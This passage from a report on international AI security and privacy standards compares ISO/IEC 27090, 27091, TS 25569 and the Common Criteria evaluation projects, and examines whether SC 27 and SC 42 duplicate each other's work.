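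The case is harder if the supplier's staff mislabelled the claims by accident, because the model might behave the same way and the insurer could not tell at first whether the cause was an attack or a mistake. ISO/IEC 27090 would apply only to an attack, while the data records recommended in ISO/IEC 42001 would be useful in both cases, so the insurer would need to start with both documents.

### Criticism of the scope and the pace

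*AI security standard 27090*, a June 2026 post by IsecT on the site ISO27001security, argues that the standard's scope is too narrow, with too little attention to design flaws, bugs, power problems and insiders, and to harm beyond the organization that owns the system. It also criticizes the standard for leaving out the use of AI for defence.

Some of these omissions are easy to defend. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has argued that because AI is software, general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some AI risks if there is guidance on applying them. A power cut affects an AI system much as it affects any other, so 27090 doesn't need to repeat the usual advice. The standard does partly cover insiders, since it covers the poisoning of training data, which an employee could carry out. It omits harm to outsiders, but 42001 already requires organizations to assess the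 consequences of their AI systems for individuals and societies. ISO27001security's *AI security standard at FDIS* (2026) says that 27090 also cites more than 100 other works, which deal with many of the wider questions.

The criticism is stronger for accidents specific to AI, such as the supplier's mislabelled claims. SC 27's own definition of information security does not require an attacker, because data can lose its integrity by mistake. A narrow scope allows a full page on each attack, but readers have to find the advice on similar accidents themselves.

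On speed, the same June post calls ISO's process a "sausage machine" and notes that the project began in the year ChatGPT appeared. But it also says that the subject is very hard to standardise and that ISO standards usually take three years or more. By that measure, four years is slow but not exceptional.

The need for consensus does not fully explain the delay. The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a set of 13 principles and requirements for securing AI, on 15 January 2026, nine months before 27090. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, national standards organizations also voted on EN 304 223, although fewer of them vote on a European standard.

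Despite the slow process, 27090 reflects developments since 2022, including prompt injection, which became a common concern only with the spread of chatbots. The delay mainly affected companies that needed an agreed text sooner. They could turn to OWASP's guide, but its contributors update it continuously, which makes it awkward to cite in a contract. A dated edition that national bodies have approved is easier to cite, and Britain has already adopted this one as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

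## Overlapping projects on privacy and security evaluation

SC 27 and SC 42 both have projects on protecting personal data in AI and on evaluating AI systems. The projects clearly overlap in subject and probably in some of their content, but no public document records either subcommittee objecting to the other's projects.

### SC 27's privacy standard, ISO/IEC 27091

SC 27 was already studying AI's effect on privacy in 2019, when SC 42 asked its own trustworthiness group to send comments by June. WG 5, SC 27's privacy group, began work on the standard ISO/IEC 27091 on 3 February 2023, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2025). The earlier study may have contributed to the standard, but no public paper documents a link.

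Work on ISO/IEC 27091 was slow at first. Chaudhuri (2024), in *ISO/ IEC SC 27 April'24 meetings*, reported to India's standards body that experts were still settling the first comments on the first working draft. That October, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 gave the project nine more months because of "unforeseen circumstances, now resolved", and moved the publication deadline to 3 November 2026. DIN accepted German comments on the draft standard until 25 February 2026. The final draft dates from 13 July, according to ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection* (2026). 27091 was still a final draft in October, when SC 27 published 27090, the companion standard on attacks.

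ISO/IEC 27091 gives guidance to any organization that develops or uses AI on identifying privacy risks across a system's life cycle, evaluating their consequences and treating them. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, a summary of the draft from December 2025, describes three main clauses. Clause 5 applies ordinary risk management to privacy in AI. Clause 6 covers threats to models, including membership inference, extraction of training data, and insiders. The remedies are generic, such as limiting access, anonymising data and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Clause 7 covers privacy engineering at each stage of the life cycle.

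The same summary criticises the draft for its narrow scope, as its author also criticised 27090. It finds that the draft does not adequately address people who withdraw their consent after a company has trained a model on their personal data, and who insist that the company delete it. Deleting the data from a database does not remove its influence on the trained model, which may have to be retrained.

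### SC 42's project on de-identifying training data

Srinivas Poosarla of Infosys, who works in both subcommittees, proposed SC 42's de-identification project at the SC 42 plenary in Seoul in April 2024. He cited the privacy risks of data scraped from the web or taken from unknown sources (Poosarla, 2024, *Report to BIS LITD30 on SC42 meeting held in April 2024*). SC 42 numbered the project 47559, assigned it to WG 2 and made Poosarla the editor. He also attended SC 27's privacy meetings in Manchester that month and joined in the review of the 27091 draft (Poosarla, 2024, *Report to BIS LITD17 on SC27 meeting held in April 2024*).

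The Indian committee that follows SC 42 discussed the item in May. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards minutes (BIS, 2024), the committee's chair, Pushpak Bhattacharyya, said that de-identification could remove the names some AI systems need to look up facts in a knowledge graph, a database that links named people, places and things. Poosarla replied that the study would address this.

The scope then widened. An early draft of the formal proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, covered "privacy preservation" in general and promised requirements as well as guidelines, which would have brought it close to the subject of 27091. The version that SC 42 sent to ballot on 29 October 2024, ISO/IEC's *Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning (ML)* (2024), is limited to guidance on de-identification. It also proposes a technical specification, a type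 of document suited to subjects that are still developing, instead of the full international standard proposed in the draft. There is no public explanation for the change, but it reduced the overlap with SC 27.

India then looked for votes. BIS's *Outcome of LITD 30/WG 2 meeting* (2024) records that Poosarla would approach experts and the committee's secretary would approach SC 42's voting members. The ballot closed on 27 January 2025. The votes and comments are not public, but DIN dates the start of the project, now called TS 25569, to 17 February, so the proposal passed. A year later the project was still at the first stage for an approved project, according to ISO/IEC's *Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning (ML)* (2026). The proposal's timetable runs to January 2028.

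### How far the privacy documents repeat each other

In 2015, three years before SC 42 first met, SC 27's WG 5 agreed to ballot the *New Work Item Proposal* for what became ISO/IEC 20889. That standard names and classifies de-identification techniques and describes how far each one reduces the risk of re-identifying people in the data. SC 27 later added ISO/IEC 27559, a framework for using de-identification.

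| Document | Owner | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 20889 | SC 27 | Terms and classes of de-identification technique | Published 2018, confirmed 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 27559 | SC 27 | A framework for using de-identification | Published 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | SC 27 | Privacy risks across the life cycle of an AI system | Final draft, October 2026 |
| TS 25569 | SC 42 | How to de-identify data when building a machine learning model | Early drafting, February 2026 |

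The SC 42 proposal claims "no overlap" with any of these. Its best argument is that ISO/IEC 20889 excludes images, audio, video and free text, all of which are common in machine learning. The proposal also points out that neither 20889 nor 27559 explains how to apply the techniques in an AI life cycle.

Suppose a bank wants to train a customer service model on recorded phone calls. It could use 27091 to identify the risk that the model will repeat a customer's account number, judge how serious that would be, and choose de-identification as a remedy. ISO/IEC 20889 would help it describe techniques such as sampling and aggregation, but these suit tables better than voices. TS 25569 should give the bank's engineers guidance on how to treat the recordings, at which stage, and how much less useful the data will become. This loss of usefulness is central to the project because the details that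 identify people are often the ones a model learns from.

Even so, "no overlap" is too strong, because both 27091 and the proposal deal with membership inference and the extraction of training data, and both recommend altering the data as a defence. An illustrative list of methods from BIS begins with k-anonymity and differential privacy, which SC 42's TR 24028 had already recommended. The list is more distinctive at the later stages, where it includes federated learning during development and, once the model is in use, encrypted inference, which lets the model work on encrypted data.

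The proposal is more convincing where it calls the two projects complementary. Under the proposal, TS 25569 would "build further on" 27091 and the two older standards. Poosarla knew the 27091 draft first-hand, which makes accidental duplication less likely. But the proposal lists no liaison committees, not even SC 27, in the space the form provides for them.

### Evaluating AI under the Common Criteria

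SC 27's WG 3 maintains ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, which governments and companies use to certify the security of IT products. The developer writes a "security target", which lists the threats to the product and the functions that counter them. A laboratory then examines the product and tries to break its security, using the methods in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045.

In April 2024 the group began preliminary work item 25240 to find out how far this approach suits AI. ISO/IEC's *Liaison Statement* (2026) calls the item an "incubator" for projects on evaluating AI. The item covers AI-specific threats and reviews terms and trustworthiness characteristics from SC 42 and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. It has produced two projects so far.

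ISO/IEC 26160 would extend 15408 and 18045 to "AI functionality", the parts of a product that depend on AI. ISO/IEC (2026) scheduled a first working draft for 12 June 2026, with expert comments due by the end of July.

ISO/IEC 25959 is narrower, defining a table for rating attacks on image recognition systems that use deep learning, such as those in face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance. Evaluators under the Common Criteria rate an attack by its "attack potential", which depends on how much time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. A product certified at a modest level must withstand only the easier attacks.

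If a gate opens when it recognises an employee's face, trying to fool it by holding up a photograph takes little effort. Designing a pattern for a pair of glasses that makes the system mistake one person for another could take an expert weeks and require a copy of the model. Once the pattern exists, though, anyone can print it, so a useful table has to separate what it takes to find an attack from what it takes to repeat it. In March 2026, WG 3 was still asking experts for more attack scenarios.

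A more basic difficulty is that the Common Criteria assume the thing under test, which they call the "target of evaluation", is an IT product installed on the customer's premises. A model that runs in the cloud and changes every few weeks does not fit that description well. WG 3 has a separate preliminary item, 25543, on whether to redefine the term for AI and cloud services, and extended that study by six months in March 2026.

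### SC 42's evaluation criteria and the testing series

SC 42 had a similar ambition in 2024. ISO/IEC's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists "Trustworthy AI systems evaluation criteria" (TAISEC) and a matching methodology (TAISEM) among ideas for future work by WG 1, the committee's foundational group. The plan gives only the titles, but the abbreviations closely resemble ITSEC and ITSEM, two European documents on security evaluation from the early 1990s that helped shape the Common Criteria. WG 1 may therefore have had in mind something like the Common Criteria that would cover trustworthiness as a whole, including fairness and transparency as well as security.

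Neither title appears in ISO/IEC's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025), either in its summary of new projects or in WG 1's roadmap, which concentrates on mapping and revising existing documents. The ideas had probably lapsed, at least for the time being. But the titles could also be missing because both roadmaps give only examples, or because WG 1 changed its convenor and SC 42 introduced a new planning template between the two plans. Some of the aim may survive in the work of SC 42's joint group on conformity assessment, which is developing a general framework for AI assessment schemes.

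SC 42's more concrete work is on testing, which it does in a joint group with SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee. The group decided to create a new series for people who work on AI as well as professional testers. The 2024 plan proposed eight parts, including an introduction, methods for systems that keep learning after release and for those that do not, and the capabilities of testing tools. Part 7 was to cover "exploratory testing" of large language models, also called red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model misbehave.

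By 2025 the series had the number 42119 and the roadmap ran to ten parts, but part 7 was not on it. The group may have been keeping that number for red teaming, or may already have started the project, so the omission does not show that the group had dropped red teaming. The roadmap also left out parts 2 and 3, which already existed as projects under other numbers, and it renumbered several later parts without reassigning the number 7.

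### What each approach would evaluate

Under 26160, a laboratory would check whether the face recognition gate's AI functions meet the security claims in the developer's security target. The table in 25959 would help the laboratory decide how difficult an attack the gate can withstand. A tester using the 42119 series would check more broadly whether the gate works as intended, for example whether it recognises employees in poor light. TAISEC might have added a check on whether it works equally well for people of different skin colours.

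The security and testing work are most alike in red teaming. A red team that tries to make a chatbot reveal confidential data does much the same work as a laboratory looking for the chatbot's weaknesses. But the laboratory works towards a certificate and measures the product against a written target, while the red team can report any harmful behaviour it finds, including bad medical advice given without any attack.

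SC 27 has a closer overlap within its own programme. Its joint group with the biometrics subcommittee is also responsible for evaluating the security of biometric systems, including face recognition. Naruki Kai of Japan edits 25959 and, in October 2024, was co-editor of that group's first project, so the people working on the two projects should at least know of each other's work.

### Evidence of duplication and dispute

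| Evidence | Privacy | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subject | Clear: personal data in machine learning | Clear: testing AI systems |
| Duplicated content | Some likely, on attacks and de-identification | Possible in red teaming; not shown |
| Objection by one subcommittee to the other | None on the public record | None on the public record |

SC 27's resolutions of October 2024 do not mention SC 42's de-identification item. This is weak evidence of agreement, because SC 27 met on 8 and 9 October and SC 42 did not circulate the formal proposal until 29 October. SC 27 could have commented on the preliminary item earlier, or on the proposal during the ballot, but no such comment is public.

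The objections on record came from elsewhere. The United States opposed the ballot on the de-identification proposal, but its reasons are not public. An American, Lenora Zimmerman, edits 27091, but connecting this to the objection would be speculation. The Indian expert Sundar Narayanan commented on the draft proposal, asking for a section on the limitations of the methods and for the scope to exclude open-source data. Neither request concerned SC 27. The request for a limitations section seems to have had some effect, because BIS's *Proposed Draft Outline for Artificial Intelligence* includes a clause on limitations.

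The March 2026 recommendations of WG 3, SC 27's security evaluation group, list six liaison statements to other groups. None is to SC 42, although WG 3 was reviewing SC 42's terms. WG 3 and SC 42 may have communicated through the liaison between SC 27 and SC 42. The structure diagram in SC 42's 2024 plan still includes AHG 4, the group supporting the enhanced liaison, so the group existed in September 2024, well after it last appeared in the plenary summaries.

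There was probably no formal dispute between the two subcommittees by late 2024, but it is less clear whether there has been one since. A formal dispute would be easier to find than one expert's criticism, because JTC 1 would have to settle it and both subcommittees have put objections to other bodies' plans in resolutions that are now public. An expert from one subcommittee could have criticised the other's project in papers that are not public. Most committee papers are not, including nearly all drafts, ballot comments and meeting reports.

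### The arguments over parallel work

The main argument for parallel projects is that they need different experts and serve different readers. For example, a privacy officer has to decide which risks a company can accept, and a data engineer has to know how removing names from the training data affects a model's accuracy. A laboratory that issues certificates needs repeatable methods and a fixed target, while a developer's own testers want to find faults early.

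Separate documents can also follow different schedules. If de-identification had been a clause of 27091, that project's nine-month extension would have delayed it. SC 27 confirms its technical specifications for three years at a time and its full standards for five, which suggests that a specification is better suited to methods that change quickly.

Conflicting terms are the most serious problem. The SC 42 proposal lists as one benefit of de-identification that it can turn personal data into non-personal data, so that a company no longer needs a legal basis to process it. Yet a company that replaces names with codes and keeps the key still holds personal data under European law. If one standard calls such data "de-identified" and another "pseudonymised", a reader could wrongly conclude that the law no longer applies. SC 27's WG 3 already has a separate study on duplicated and inconsistent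 terms in its own standards 15408 and 18045, and terms borrowed from SC 42 will add to that work.

Parallel projects also compete for the same experts. In October 2024 SC 27 cancelled several preliminary items for lack of support and urged national bodies to check that their registered experts intended to take part. SC 42 had 61 active projects by September 2025, up from 44 a year earlier, and named "call fatigue" as a problem. The two subcommittees held their October 2024 plenaries in the same week. Within WG 3, Jade Stewart, Kwangwoo Lee and Hee Bong Choi edit or co-edit the incubator item and both projects that came out of it.

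Adopters have to work out which documents they need. In its proposal, SC 42 justifies another standard by listing six that mention de-identification without explaining how to carry it out in machine learning. That is a fair argument for the guidance, but the bank with its recorded calls would then have four documents to read on de-identification and AI privacy, from two subcommittees. SC 42 could help, without merging any projects, by using SC 27's terms in TS 25569 and naming the technique from 20889 that each method applies.
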